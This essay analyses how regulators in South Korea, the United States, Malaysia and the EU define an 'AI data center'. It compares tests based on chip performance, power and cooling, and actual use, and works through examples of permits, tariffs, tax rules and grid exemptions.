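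A chip test also doesn't identify what kind of building the chips are in. A hospital that uses twenty L4s to read scans owns twenty upper-tier accelerators, but it would be odd to call its server room an AI data center. Any regulator who uses the chip entry for permits or taxes must therefore add a minimum number of chips or a minimum share of the building's equipment, and the export rules offer no guidance on shares.

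The export rule's TPP measure would mislead grid planners, because data halls with the same TPP can need very different amounts of electricity for their chips. An operator can reach 12 million TPP with 758 H100s, which at 700 watts each draw about half a megawatt. Reaching the same total with H20s takes 5,068 chips at 400 watts each, which draw about two megawatts, or about four times as much.

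## Defining an AI data center by its power and cooling

An official concerned with electricity could identify an AI data center by its power and cooling instead of examining its chips. South Korea plans to define AI data centers this way from March 2027, and its officials would add up the power supplied to racks of accelerators. In the United States, S. 4214, a bill for a moratorium on AI data centers, also has a test of power and cooling. That test doesn't mention accelerators, so officials would infer from the building that it is used for AI.

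### The case for power and cooling

Developers have to settle a data center's power and cooling long before they install the chips. Electrical drawings list the capacity of each transformer and the power available to each row of racks. Mechanical drawings show whether coolant pipes run to the racks or fans alone cool them. With these drawings, a planning officer can classify a building before it is built. A test based on chips has to wait until the developer picks them, and construction typically takes 18 to 36 months, long enough for a new generation of chips to come out.

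Once the site is open, an inspector can compare the drawings with the equipment. Circuit breakers and distribution units carry rating labels, and coolant hoses are easy to see at the back of a rack. The inspector doesn't need to log in to any computer, so the operator's customers can keep their models and data private.

The equipment is also hard to fake. A hall built for ordinary 8 kW racks can't take a 140 kW rack until the owner installs heavier cables, coolant pipes and more equipment to release heat outdoors. An operator can quickly relabel a hall as "AI", but upgrading its power and cooling to match is expensive. If the regulator is worried about the grid, megawatts also measure the burden on it directly.

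A data center's drawings show how much power and cooling the building can support, but not what equipment its owner will install. Supercomputers for weather forecasting also use dense, liquid-cooled racks, as AI systems do. South Korea's drafters dealt with this by counting only the power that goes to accelerators.

### South Korea's special act

On May 7, 2026, South Korea's National Assembly passed a special act to promote AI data centers. It takes effect on March 10, 2027. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, explains that lawmakers wanted to address the power shortages and complicated licensing that hindered investment. The act leaves part of the definition of an AI data center to a presidential decree. According to Shin & Kim's Korean summary, Article 2 covers facilities under Article 25(1) of the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, if their equipment and scale meet the decree's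 standards. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Prepare Subordinate Statutes for AI Data Center Special Act* reported that the Ministry of Science and ICT formed a group in June to prepare the decree.

The decree matters because a facility that doesn't meet its definition gets none of the act's benefits. The most valuable benefit is an exemption from the grid impact assessment, which reviews how a large electricity user will affect the regional power network. Data centers account for 93% of the volume in applications for this assessment, according to *AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터* (최, 2026).

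Developers can also send all their permit applications through the science ministry. Under the draft decree, the ministry must pass the documents within 7 days to the responsible agencies, which have 10 days to reply. If an agency misses that deadline, the process can go ahead on the documents already submitted. The ministry then reviews the project within 30 days and submits it to a national AI committee for approval, after which each agency starts its own permit procedure. The act doesn't guarantee developers a permit, but they get an answer by a known date.

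Smaller benefits relax the building rules. AI data centers need 20% fewer parking spaces than normally required, and local governments can increase the reduction to as much as 50%. Large buildings in South Korea must include works of art in proportion to their floor area, but AI data centers outside the Seoul region may exclude server and cooling rooms from that area. The ministry justifies the easier rules on the grounds that AI data centers have few staff and visitors for their size. The same is true of any data center, so these benefits give operators of ordinary data centers a reason to seek the AI label too.

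### Why the drafters chose power over computing performance

The drafting group presented its approach at a public forum in Seoul on September 9. It had considered a threshold based on how much computing a facility can do, like those US export officials use for chips. Song Do-young, a lawyer in the group, said it preferred power because accelerators are getting faster so quickly that a few machines could soon meet any threshold based on performance, according to 한 (2026), in *AI 데이터센터 특별법 하위법령 윤곽…시설 인정 기준은 '전력'*. Song argued that an operator shouldn't receive the act's benefits for putting a single accelerator or rack in an ordinary data center. Companies that the ministry consulted had no great objection to using power.

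An example using TPP, the export-control score, illustrates the concern about performance. Suppose that in 2020 a government had set its threshold at the combined TPP of 2,500 NVIDIA A100s, which draw 1 MW at 400 watts each. About 790 H100s would reach the same total, as would about 350 of the newer B200s, which would fill only five racks at 72 to a rack.

As chips become more efficient, a facility using the same amount of power can do more AI work, so a power threshold meant to limit computing would gradually allow more of it. That matters little for the Korean act, which offers help with grid connections, permits and buildings. A 5 MW hall needs the same grid connection whether its chips are fast or slow. It matters more for export controls, because the exporting government worries about how much computing a buyer can do and cares little about how much electricity the buyer uses.

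### From 10 MW to 5 MW

The ministry's first draft offered two ways to qualify, both based on AI equipment power, which is the total power a facility is designed to supply to racks holding AI accelerators. A large facility could qualify on the amount of this power alone. A smaller one needed a minimum amount and also had to show that AI made up most of its IT power. 최 (2026), in *AIDC 가르는 '기술기준' 나왔다*, says the aim was to admit large sites quickly while stopping small and medium-sized centers full of ordinary servers from relabeling themselves as AI data centers to get the benefits.

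The science ministry lowered every number before it published the draft decree on November 20:

| Way to qualify | First draft | Draft of November 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By scale | AI equipment power of at least 10 MW | AI equipment power of at least 5 MW |
| By share | At least 300 kW, and at least 60% of IT power | At least 250 kW, and at least 50% of IT power |

Companies had asked for lower thresholds because of existing data centers. 최 (2026), in *정부, AIDC 진입 장벽 낮춘다…하위법령 입법예고 앞두고 기준 완화 가닥*, reports that a new AI data center can reach 10 MW without much trouble, but the owner of an older one often can't move out all the ordinary servers and convert the whole building. Under the first draft, the owner of a center with 30 MW of IT power would have had to give a third of it to accelerator racks, but now a sixth is enough.

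The share of IT power going to accelerator racks decides the outcome only for facilities with less than 10 MW of IT power. If a facility with 10 MW or more gives half of it to accelerator racks, it has at least 5 MW of AI equipment power and already qualifies by scale. The draft sets no minimum share for facilities above that size, so a 500 MW campus could qualify with 1% of its power, or 5 MW, going to accelerators.

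The new numbers correspond to small installations. At 140 kW per rack, the density of Microsoft's site near Atlanta, 36 racks reach 5 MW and would occupy about 18 square meters of floor, not counting aisles and cooling equipment. Two such racks would meet the 250 kW minimum.

The number of chips that meets the 250 kW minimum depends heavily on the power assumed per chip. 최 puts it at about 280 GPUs, or roughly 890 watts each. A Vera Rubin rack draws up to 227 kW for 72 GPUs, and at that power 250 kW covers only 79. A single Vera Rubin rack therefore falls just short of the minimum, consistent with Song's view that one rack shouldn't be enough. A rack with 11% more power would exceed the minimum, and would qualify if it also accounted for half of the facility's IT power.

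### What the November draft requires

Article 3 of the draft sets three other conditions, as described in 박 (2026), *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화*. A facility must have accelerators such as GPUs or NPUs, it must have the power and cooling equipment needed to run them, and its design ratio of facility power to IT power may not exceed 1.5.

The design ratio is power usage effectiveness calculated from the capacities in the plans instead of meter readings. Designers size cooling for the hottest days and for every rack at full power, so a facility's ratio is normally lower in operation than in the design. The ministry says a design ratio of 1.5 corresponds to about 1.3 or 1.4 in practice. That would exclude many existing centers, since the worldwide average is 1.52. But a new cloud data center with no accelerators could easily meet the condition, because it depends on the building's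 efficiency and not on whether the computing is AI.

The AI part of the definition therefore depends almost entirely on AI equipment power and on what counts as an "AI rack" (인공지능랙). Counting by rack is practical because electrical drawings show the power to each rack, not each chip. However, this method also includes the CPUs, switches and power supplies that share a rack with the accelerators, and may exclude equipment that supports the accelerators from a neighboring rack.

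Only 16 of the 40 racks in NVIDIA's standard Vera Rubin group hold GPUs, and at 227 kW each they total 3.6 MW. A building with one group would fall short of the 5 MW threshold on its GPU racks and would have to qualify by its AI share. If officials count only racks with accelerators, the group's CPU, storage and switch racks lower that share even if the building does only AI work. If they count all 40 racks, an operator could classify storage racks as AI by connecting them to a few GPUs.

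A minimum power density would narrow the definition further. The drafting group was still considering one in September, but *비수도권 AIDC 50㎿ 이하 전평 면제…인정 기준도 구체화* (박 and 강, 2026) does not list one among the conditions in the November draft. The ministry had said it would leave some technical details to official notices because the technology changes so fast, and a density figure could still appear in one.

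Operators must notify the ministry before construction starts, again 30 days before opening, and within 30 days of any relevant change. The early notice is useful because power appears in the plans so early. At the September forum, the drafting group said officials would check that the notification gives consistent figures for the facility's design power, the AI equipment power, and the power contracted from KEPCO, the national electricity company. A developer who claims 20 MW of accelerator racks but has contracted for only 10 MW of electricity would be easy to catch. The check is less useful against a developer who builds a real 20 MW hall but exaggerates how many of its racks will hold accelerators.

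### Rented space, efficient chips and factory-built modules

In a colocation data center, the building's operator may not own any of the computers. The drafting group decided early on that who owns the computers shouldn't affect whether a facility qualifies. The November draft expressly includes facilities that provide space, power, communications and cooling for AI racks that someone else owns or manages.

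A definition based on power suits colocation better than one based on chips, because the landlord designs the electrical supply and cooling and can document both without seeing inside a tenant's servers. But the landlord may have to file the first notification before any tenant has signed a lease, so the figure for AI equipment power is partly a forecast of who will rent the space. *1 GW Costs 70 Trillion Won, but Not a Single Company Benefits* (Kim, 2026) reports that South Korea's tax rules are stricter about leased facilities, and *AIDC 세액공제, 반도체 수준으로 높여야* (홍, 2026) describes a call to extend tax support to colocation.

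At the forum, a representative of Rebellions, a Korean maker of neural processing units (NPUs), warned that a power test could work against companies like it, according to *모듈형·NPU도 고려해야"…정부, AIDC 특별법 세부기준 다듬는다* (한, 2026). NPUs are accelerators designed specifically for AI models, and Korean companies sell theirs partly on low power consumption. Efficient chips lower both a rack's power density and the AI share of a building's power.

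The arithmetic supports Rebellions. A center that supplies 4 MW to GPU racks and 4 MW to everything else has an AI share of 50%. If the owner replaces the GPUs with NPUs that do the same work with half the power, the AI equipment uses 2 MW and its share falls to 33%. The center no longer qualifies as an AI data center, although it does as much AI work as before and draws less power from the grid.

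Rebellions asked for density requirements that vary by type of accelerator. Song replied that the group was studying centers with a mix of GPUs and NPUs, and would keep in mind the government's policy of supporting Korean AI chips. Leaving out a minimum density would remove half of the problem, and the cut from 60% to 50% reduces the other half. To remove the problem completely, the ministry would have to adjust each chip's power for its efficiency. Officials would then need a list of approved accelerators with a score for each, much like the one exporters use, and the power test would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

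The forum also discussed modular data centers, which manufacturers build in sections at a factory and assemble on site. South Korea's Building Act doesn't make clear whether such a section is a building or equipment, so permit offices interpret it differently. One company asked the drafters to treat modular electrical rooms as equipment and simplify their permits. The drafting group agreed that the rules needed improvement but said a decree under this act couldn't create exceptions to the Building Act. An exception would require an amendment to the Building Act or a trial under the country's system for testing new technology outside normal rules.

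### The 50 MW limit on the grid exemption

Under Article 17 of the draft, a facility that meets the definition is exempt from the grid assessment only if it is also outside the Seoul region and has a contract power of 50 MW or less. Contract power is the maximum demand a customer agrees with KEPCO in its supply contract. The exemption covers new buildings, extensions and conversions. Under the September plan, officials would judge an extension or conversion by the facility's total contract power afterward, so an owner couldn't add 40 MW to an existing 40 MW site and count only the new part.

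Two ministries had disagreed about the limit. The science ministry wanted to exempt facilities up to 100 MW so that large ones could open sooner. The Ministry of Climate, Energy and Environment, which runs the assessments, wanted to keep the limit below 50 MW because it feared overloading the grid. The draft is close to the climate ministry's position. 강 attributes the choice partly to the effect large AI data centers would have on regional grids.

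Larger projects get faster assessments instead of an exemption. The climate ministry plans to move projects to the front of the queue if they are on the government's list of major projects or have applied for combined permits. In special AI data center zones, facilities of any size will go through only the technical part of the assessment.

The draft measures power in two ways. The 5 MW threshold counts power to accelerator racks, but the 50 MW limit counts power for the whole site, including cooling. A site with a design ratio of 1.5 that contracts for its full design power can have about 33 MW of IT power within the limit. If it qualifies by scale, only 5 MW of that has to go to accelerators. An exempt "AI data center" could therefore use 85% of its IT power for ordinary computing, and the grid would have to supply all of that power without an assessment.

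KEPCO pointed out at the forum that an exemption doesn't guarantee electricity. The company must still study how to supply each site, and the operator must wait until KEPCO can supply the power. KEPCO had already done technical reviews for data centers totaling about 80 gigawatts, which is large even compared with the country's peak demand. A developer who reserves capacity and never builds can keep others from using it.

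An early draft had no rule against purely speculative claims. The November draft requires developers to name a construction start date within one year of their notification, and the ministry has said it may add further measures. The new rule should discourage such claims, although a year is still a long time for other developers to wait.

The same definition may soon bring an extra permit requirement as well as benefits. 최 (2026) reports in *AIDC 특별법 시행 넉 달 전인데 '지자체장 허가' 개정안 추진?* that ten lawmakers led by Chae Hyun-il have proposed an amendment to the act that would require AI data centers above a certain size to get a separate permit from the local government. Chae's office cited a part of Seoul's Yeongdeungpo district with four operating data centers and nine more on the way, some next to schools. The amendment leaves the size to another decree. If it passes, an operator just below 5 MW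 of AI equipment power may have to decide whether faster permits are worth needing an additional one.

None of these numbers is final. The science ministry will hold a public hearing on December 9, 2026, and accept comments until December 30.

### The physical test in S. 4214

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to stop AI data centers from going up, so their bill needs a definition for the opposite purpose. S. 4214 has a test based on using AI "at scale", and a physical one. To meet the physical test, a facility must exceed 20 MW and have at least one of two features:

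- It delivers 20 kW or more to a single rack.
- It uses liquid to cool its components.

The numbers have a sound engineering basis. Twenty kilowatts is more than twice the average for an ordinary rack and close to the point where air cooling starts to fail. An operator who avoids liquid cooling by cooling dense racks with air would still meet the 20 kW condition. The 20 MW minimum leaves out hospital server rooms and most company data centers, even if their racks are dense.

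The test also avoids several problems the Korean drafters ran into. It works the same way for GPUs, NPUs and future chips, and an inspector doesn't need to know which racks hold accelerators. A landlord can't claim not to know what tenants have installed, because the landlord supplies the power and coolant.

But the physical test doesn't mention accelerators or any other part that distinguishes AI from ordinary computing. A supercomputer that runs climate simulations on CPUs meets it if the site is large enough and the processors are liquid-cooled. A cloud region that has never run an AI model could also meet it. On a literal reading, a single 20 kW rack would be enough to qualify a site with 40 MW of IT power, which has about 5,000 racks at the average of 7.8 kW per rack.

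Supporters of a moratorium could reply that a 40 MW site strains the grid and disturbs its neighbors whatever it computes. That is a fair argument for stopping large data centers in general, but then the 20 MW minimum would be enough, and the conditions on racks and cooling would be unnecessary. If the aim is to slow down AI in particular, the test should not cover any CPU supercomputers.

### One site under both definitions

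Suppose a company plans a data center outside the Seoul region with 40 MW of IT power. Ordinary cloud servers will use 34 MW, and liquid-cooled accelerator racks will use 6 MW, or 15% of the total.

South Korea's first draft would not have classified this building as an AI data center, because 6 MW is below the 10 MW minimum and 15% is far below the 60% minimum. The November draft would, provided the design ratio is 1.5 or lower, because 6 MW exceeds the new 5 MW minimum and the share no longer matters. The company could then use the combined permit procedure and the easier parking rules for the whole building, even though 85% of its IT power goes to cloud servers.

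The company would probably still need a grid assessment, because the site needs 60 MW of facility power at a design ratio of 1.5 and 52 MW even at 1.3. To stay within 50 MW, the design ratio would have to be 1.25 or lower. The company could also drop about 7 MW of cloud servers from the plan, which would bring a site with a ratio of 1.5 down to 50 MW and raise its AI share to 18%.

The same building would meet the physical test in S. 4214 easily. It exceeds 20 MW and has liquid-cooled racks, so an American official could classify it without finding out that accelerators use 6 MW. Small changes to the plan make the two definitions disagree:

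| Planned site | South Korea's November draft | Physical test in S. 4214 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 MW of IT power, 6 MW of it for liquid-cooled accelerator racks | Covered, by scale | Covered |
| The same site with 4 MW for accelerator racks | Not covered: under 5 MW, and a 10% share | Covered |
| 40 MW of IT power, with liquid-cooled CPUs and no accelerators | Not covered | Covered |
| 40 MW of IT power, 6 MW of it for accelerators in air-cooled racks below 20 kW, and no denser racks elsewhere | Covered, by scale | Not covered |
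| 8 MW of IT power, 4.5 MW of it for accelerator racks | Covered, by share (56%) | Not covered: under 20 MW |

The Korean draft produces the more sensible result in the third and fourth rows because it counts the accelerators' power, but applying it requires knowing where the accelerators are. If the company in the example had 4.9 MW of accelerator racks and reported 5.1 MW, its drawings, supply contract and electricity meter could all look the same as if the report were correct. An official would have to check each rack to find the error, or trust the company's list.

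## Defining an AI data center by what it is used for

An official who doubts a company's list of accelerator racks could instead ask what the computers are doing. Several governments have written rules that cover a data center if it trains or runs AI models, whatever chips and cooling it has.

The main argument for a use test is that AI is an activity, and a data center's equipment is only indirect evidence of it. A use test could distinguish a weather service from an AI developer even if their racks were identical. It would also correct both errors of the physical test in S. 4214, which covers CPU supercomputers and misses AI services that run on less dense, air-cooled racks.

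A use test should also need fewer revisions than the chip and power tests, which officials keep changing. "Training an AI model" will probably mean much the same thing when today's accelerators are obsolete. The weakness of a use test is that it has to define AI, which a test based on chip scores does not need to do.

Officials have a lot of experience with tests based on use. For example, some farm machinery enters the United States under special tariff terms, and customs officers require importers to document its actual use. But a harvester is hard to use for anything except farming, while an accelerator can switch from training a model to simulating a hurricane within hours. A workable test for data centers therefore has to specify what is measured, over what period, by whom and from whose records. Most of the rules written so far leave at least one of these unspecified.

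### Electricity "dedicated to" AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, on July 23, 2025. It offers large projects faster environmental reviews, sites on federal land, and possible loans, grants and tax incentives. It defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load "dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation".

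The order counts only electricity load dedicated to AI, so a campus that adds 150 MW and gives 90 MW of it to AI falls short. Developers seek permits before they build, so the figure has to be their own forecast. The order doesn't define "dedicated", specify how long the load must stay dedicated, or assign anyone to check. By contrast, it has the Secretary of Commerce determine whether a sponsor has committed enough money.

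The word "simulation" is ambiguous. If "AI" describes every item in the list, the order covers only simulation for AI, such as a virtual warehouse in which robots learn to move boxes. If "AI" describes only "inference", a supercomputer for climate research could qualify. The order's opening section is about AI data centers, which favors the first reading. The ambiguity has little practical effect for now, because the largest US government supercomputers draw about 30 MW.

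To get the benefits, a facility must also be a "Qualifying Project", and there are four ways to become one:

- The sponsor commits at least $500 million in capital spending.
- The project adds more than 100 MW of electric load.
- The project protects national security.
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

These conditions rule out almost no data center that meets the definition, because any such facility already adds more than 100 MW. Whether a data center qualifies therefore nearly always depends on the wording about AI use.

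Projects can get around them, however, because the four routes are also open to "Covered Component Projects", which supply things that AI data centers depend on. The order's list of components includes power lines, gas turbines, chips, network switches and data storage. A storage center with no accelerators could qualify if an AI data center depends on it, as Microsoft's storage building beside its Wisconsin cluster might. This is a sensible way to handle supporting equipment, but it also lets in facilities that do no AI work themselves.

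The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a fact sheet on the order, leaves out the AI condition and refers to data centers that need more than 100 MW of new load. The order's text takes precedence, but its drafters may have assumed that nearly every new data center of that size would be for AI.

### The same definition at customs

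Customs officers now use the order's definition to decide import duties. A 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips took effect on January 15, 2026. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026), the duty is zero if the chips are for use in a US data center. The agency defines "data center" in the order's words, including the 100 MW minimum.

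Whether the tariff applies depends on both a chip's specifications and its use. The tariff covers chips within two narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth, one of which includes the H200. The law firm White & Case concludes in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) that the real targets are H200s and AMD MI325Xs that pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. The firm thinks the tariff is unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the country.

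That is probably the aim, but the 100 MW minimum fits it badly. An established company that imports H200s for a 40 MW data center used only for AI would not qualify for the data center exemption, because the site is too small. The exemptions for consumer and industrial applications exclude data centers, so the company would have to claim that the chips are for research, repairs or a public agency. Otherwise, on a literal reading, it would owe 25%, while a competitor with a 101 MW site would owe nothing.

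The exemption saves an importer $25 million on $100 million worth of servers, and the importer claims it on its own word. Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* (2026), a customs broker's form, has the importer sign for the goods and accept responsibility for them. White & Case notes that the government's instructions don't specify what evidence an importer needs. EY (2026) advises importers to prepare documents and certificates anyway, because the duty depends on intended use. A company importing servers for its own building can do this easily, but a distributor may not know at the port which data center will eventually buy them.

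### One GPU and 20 percent

Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054) would deny AI data centers bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the cost of equipment in the year it goes into service instead of over several years. At a 21% tax rate, fully deducting $1 billion of servers cuts the first year's tax by $210 million. The ordinary five-year schedule allows a 20% deduction in the first year, which cuts that year's tax by $42 million. The company would get the remaining deductions in later years, so the bill would delay $168 million of tax savings.

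The bill covers a building or group of buildings dedicated to running computing and network equipment if it has at least one GPU and is a facility "at least 20 percent of which is used for developing or operating artificial intelligence". A separate part of the bill, on disclosure, applies to data centers of 25 MW or more whether or not they do AI work.

The GPU condition excludes very few data centers, because a single card satisfies it. It may also miss some AI data centers, because the bill defines a GPU as a circuit designed to accelerate image rendering, graphics processing and parallel computation. Google's TPUs are built for parallel computation but not for rendering images, so the owner of a building with only TPUs could argue that it contains no GPU.

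S. 5054 takes its definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. That includes chatbots, but also a bank's fraud checks and the software that ranks advertisements, much of which runs on ordinary CPUs. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 exempts commercial recommender systems, but the bill would count them toward the 20%.

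A building that meets all these conditions is still not an "AI data center" if it has a Gold or Platinum certificate from LEED, a green-building rating system. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency could also accept an equivalent standard. Two identical halls could train the same model, but only the one without a certificate would legally be an AI data center. A tax break for greener buildings is reasonable, but the law would be clearer if it called both halls AI data centers and let the certified one keep the deduction. Otherwise, anyone who reuses the definition in another law, as customs officials reused the executive order's, will also copy the green-building exception.

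The bill denies bonus depreciation for any property used in an AI data center, including ordinary servers. A bank that rents space in a colocation building for its payment system could lose the deduction because other tenants' AI work pushes the building's AI share past 20%. The bank could not calculate that share, and the landlord might not be able to either.

King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's review of Warner's proposals, notes that the bill doesn't specify how to calculate the 20%. Grammatically, the percentage refers to the building, which suggests floor area. The bill also sets no date or period for the calculation. Companies claim bonus depreciation for the year equipment enters service, so that year is the natural choice, but an owner could then change the building's use without any stated consequence. The taxpayer would make the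 first calculation, and the tax authorities might examine it years later. King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends, although Congress may return to the issue in 2027.

### Calculating the 20% for one site

An imaginary site with 40 MW of IT power shows how much depends on the method. The following figures are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to check:

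- The site has 80 accelerator racks, each with 72 accelerators and a power supply of 125 kW, for a total of 10 MW.
- It also has 3,000 ordinary racks, each with 30 CPUs and a power supply of 10 kW, for a total of 30 MW.
- Each rack takes up 2.5 square meters, including its share of the aisles, and the liquid-cooling equipment takes up another 400 square meters.
- All the chips run constantly. The accelerators spend 70% of their time on AI and the rest on scientific simulation and video. The ordinary racks do no AI work.

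A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The site has 5,760 accelerators and 90,000 CPUs, not counting the few CPUs inside the accelerator racks.

| What officials measure | AI part of the total | AI share | AI data center at 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supplied to accelerator racks | 10 of 40 MW | 25% | Yes |
| The same power, adjusted for time spent on AI | 7 of 40 MW | 17.5% | No |
| Floor area | 600 of 8,100 square meters | 7% | No |
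| Chip-hours of all processors | 4,032 of 95,760 each hour | 4% | No |
| Chip-hours of accelerators only | 4,032 of 5,760 each hour | 70% | Yes |

AI's share of the floor area is low because accelerator racks use so much power in little space. If the owner kept the 3,000 ordinary racks and added accelerator racks with cooling space in proportion, it would take 250 accelerator racks to reach 20% of the floor. Those racks would draw about 31 MW, or 51% of the site's IT power. So the reading that best fits the bill's grammar would exempt many buildings in which nearly half the electricity goes to AI.

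The definition of AI can also change the result. Suppose a tenth of the work on the ordinary servers is fraud detection and ad ranking. Counting that work as AI adds 3 MW of AI use and raises the time-adjusted power share from 17.5% to 25%, so the site becomes an AI data center without any change to its equipment. A test based on revenue would be even less stable, because AI's share of revenue would change whenever the rental price of accelerators changed.

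Power supplied to accelerator racks is the easiest of these to document, but it measures what the owner installed, not what anyone used. Chip-hours measure use more directly, but the operator owns the records, and an operator that rents out whole machines may not know what its customers run on them. A tax rule that specified power and a test year would probably be good enough, provided everyone understood it as an approximation.

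### AI models "at scale"

S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), covers sites that meet its physical test and also any site "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". It does not define that use by a percentage. The 20 MW minimum applies only to the physical test, so a site of any size could be covered because of its use.

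The bill doesn't define "at scale" or "artificial intelligence". Scale could refer to the number of chips, the size of the model or the number of users, and a data center can be large by one measure and small by another. For example, a small translation model can serve millions of people from a few racks. The clause probably doesn't cover a hospital that runs one scan-reading model on twenty accelerators, but it might cover a chain of two hundred hospitals running the same model from one site.

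The clause also works poorly for new construction, the bill's main target, because a data center that doesn't exist yet is not "used" for anything. The physical test avoids this problem because it covers what a site is "designed or equipped" to do. Unless a court read "used" to include intended use, the clause would mainly affect upgrades to existing AI sites, which the moratorium would also stop.

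The bill would let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. These powers would help the department establish how many accelerators a site has and what they run, but the department would still have to decide how much counts as "at scale". Neither the executive order nor S. 5054 gives officials comparable powers to find out what a data center is doing.

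Another section of the bill uses the same phrase to restrict exports. It would ban sending chips, or products that contain them, to countries without comparable AI laws if the goods are for an AI data center or for training or deploying models at scale. The ban has no TPP threshold and covers ordinary computers, storage systems and network equipment, so the seller of a network switch would have to find out what its customer's data center is used for.

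### South Korea's main-purpose test

South Korea defines AI data centers by power in its special act but by use in its tax rules. In autumn 2025, the finance ministry's draft amendment extended an investment tax credit to data center equipment whose main purpose is to provide AI services based on designated strategic technologies. The clause lists servers (including those with GPUs and NPUs), storage, and equipment for power, ventilation and cooling. It doesn't set a percentage for "main purpose" or a way to measure it.

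Kim reports that the credit is 15% for large and mid-sized companies, while the rate for cloud services is 1%. On equipment worth 1 trillion won, classifying a data center as AI rather than cloud therefore increases the credit by 140 billion won.

"Main" suggests more than half, but the Korean clause is as unclear as Warner's bill about what to measure. The clause does have the advantage of applying to equipment rather than the whole building, so a company with a mixed site could claim the credit for its accelerator racks and leave out its cloud servers. But some equipment serves both AI and other uses. In the 40 MW example, a chiller that serves every rack does about three quarters of its work for ordinary servers, so AI is not its main purpose and the company might get no AI credit for it.

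Use could be measured in hours. The article of the tax rules that governs these credits already counts hours for some facilities, and a draft amendment from March 2026 would include hours of temporary use. But hours wouldn't work for the chiller, which serves both kinds of rack at the same time.

When a data center is leased, it is unclear whose use counts, because in a colocation building the tenants provide the AI services. Cho Moon-kyun, a finance ministry official, told a forum in August 2026 that tax credits are in principle for investment in a company's own business, according to Kim. Lee Young-tak of SK Telecom objected that no single company could use all of a one-gigawatt AI data center, which costs more than 70 trillion won.

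Lee's argument is persuasive on the definition, since accelerators do the same work whoever owns the building. The finance ministry's concern is more about who deserves a subsidy. A rule could deal with that separately, for instance by letting landlords claim the credit only for space they lease to AI companies.

### Approval of a proposed use

Malaysia judges each data center application by its proposed use. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on February 24, 2026, that new applications unrelated to AI "have already been stopped" (Luqman Amin, *Non-AI data centre investments curbed over water, energy concerns*, 2026). He said the government had been limiting such projects for almost two years, and that it easily approves projects that bring benefits in high technology and AI.

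Anwar gave no percentage, chip count or other criterion. Baker McKenzie (2025) had asked the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, which evaluates all data center applications, about its procedure. The agency had an application form but no written guideline. The government planned to launch a national data center framework in October 2025, but w.media's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers* (2026) reported that experts still disagreed about what Anwar's statement meant.

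Because the policy is unwritten, officials can turn down a project that mentions AI only in its marketing, without having to prove that it misses a threshold. But a developer planning a cloud region with 20% of its power for accelerators can't tell in advance whether the project will count as "AI-related", and every developer has a reason to promise some AI use. The policy also fits poorly with its stated purpose. Anwar justified the restriction by data centers' demand for water and electricity, but acknowledged that AI data centers need a lot of both. The policy makes more sense as a way to reserve scarce power for projects the government considers valuable.

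A developer may also be unable to use a data center as proposed. Since November 2026, many Malaysian buyers have needed a US license to buy advanced chips. A developer could get approval for an AI data center, fail to obtain the chips, and then want to fill the building with ordinary servers.

The European Union also judges proposals, but only for a few sites. In January 2026 it amended the regulation on EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing program, to support "AI gigafactories". The law requires these to be large enough to develop very large AI models and run them for many users. The European Commission has indicated a size of about 100,000 advanced AI chips.

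This description would be too vague for a tax that thousands of companies had to calculate for themselves. The vagueness matters less in a competition for public money, because officials can study each bid and write the promised use into the funding agreement. They can then ask for operating records as a condition of payment.

### AI training as an end use

Export officials can regulate what a data center is used for without classifying the building. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on training AI models as an end use. It warned that exporters may need a license if they know both that a buyer, such as a foreign cloud company, will use advanced chips to train models for a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the models are for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

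This test sets no minimum share of a data center's work. One training job for a military intelligence agency is enough to meet it, even if the data center spends the rest of the year on ordinary cloud services. That suits the test's purpose, because the harm from the model doesn't depend on how much of the data center was used to train it.

The test depends on what the exporter knows. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly likely, and deliberately ignoring the evidence is no defense. But a seller in California has little chance of learning what a customer's customer trains in Southeast Asia two years later. Companion guidance therefore listed warning signs, such as a data center that can't show it has the power and cooling to run the chips, which means exporters have to judge the use by looking at the physical equipment.

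### Whether a data center is itself an AI system

A law about AI can also affect data centers without mentioning them. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill defined an AI system as "any data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that operates, even partly, "using artificial intelligence".

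Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* (2026) argues that this definition included AI data centers. The advocacy group, which opposed the ban, relies partly on the words "hardware" and "utility". It also cites an exception for state laws that streamline licensing, permitting and zoning to help AI adoption, which it thinks would make sense only for buildings. The National Conference of State Legislatures had similarly warned the House committee in a letter that the ban would circumvent states' authority over permitting, building and operating data centers.

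There are good reasons to doubt this reading. Data centers run AI but don't normally use it to operate. The ban applied to systems "entered into interstate commerce", a phrase that fits products better than buildings. The exception for permitting and zoning also mentioned routing, and all three could concern delivery drones or driverless taxis rather than data centers. The ban also exempted laws that treat AI and other systems alike, so it probably wouldn't have blocked an ordinary building code.

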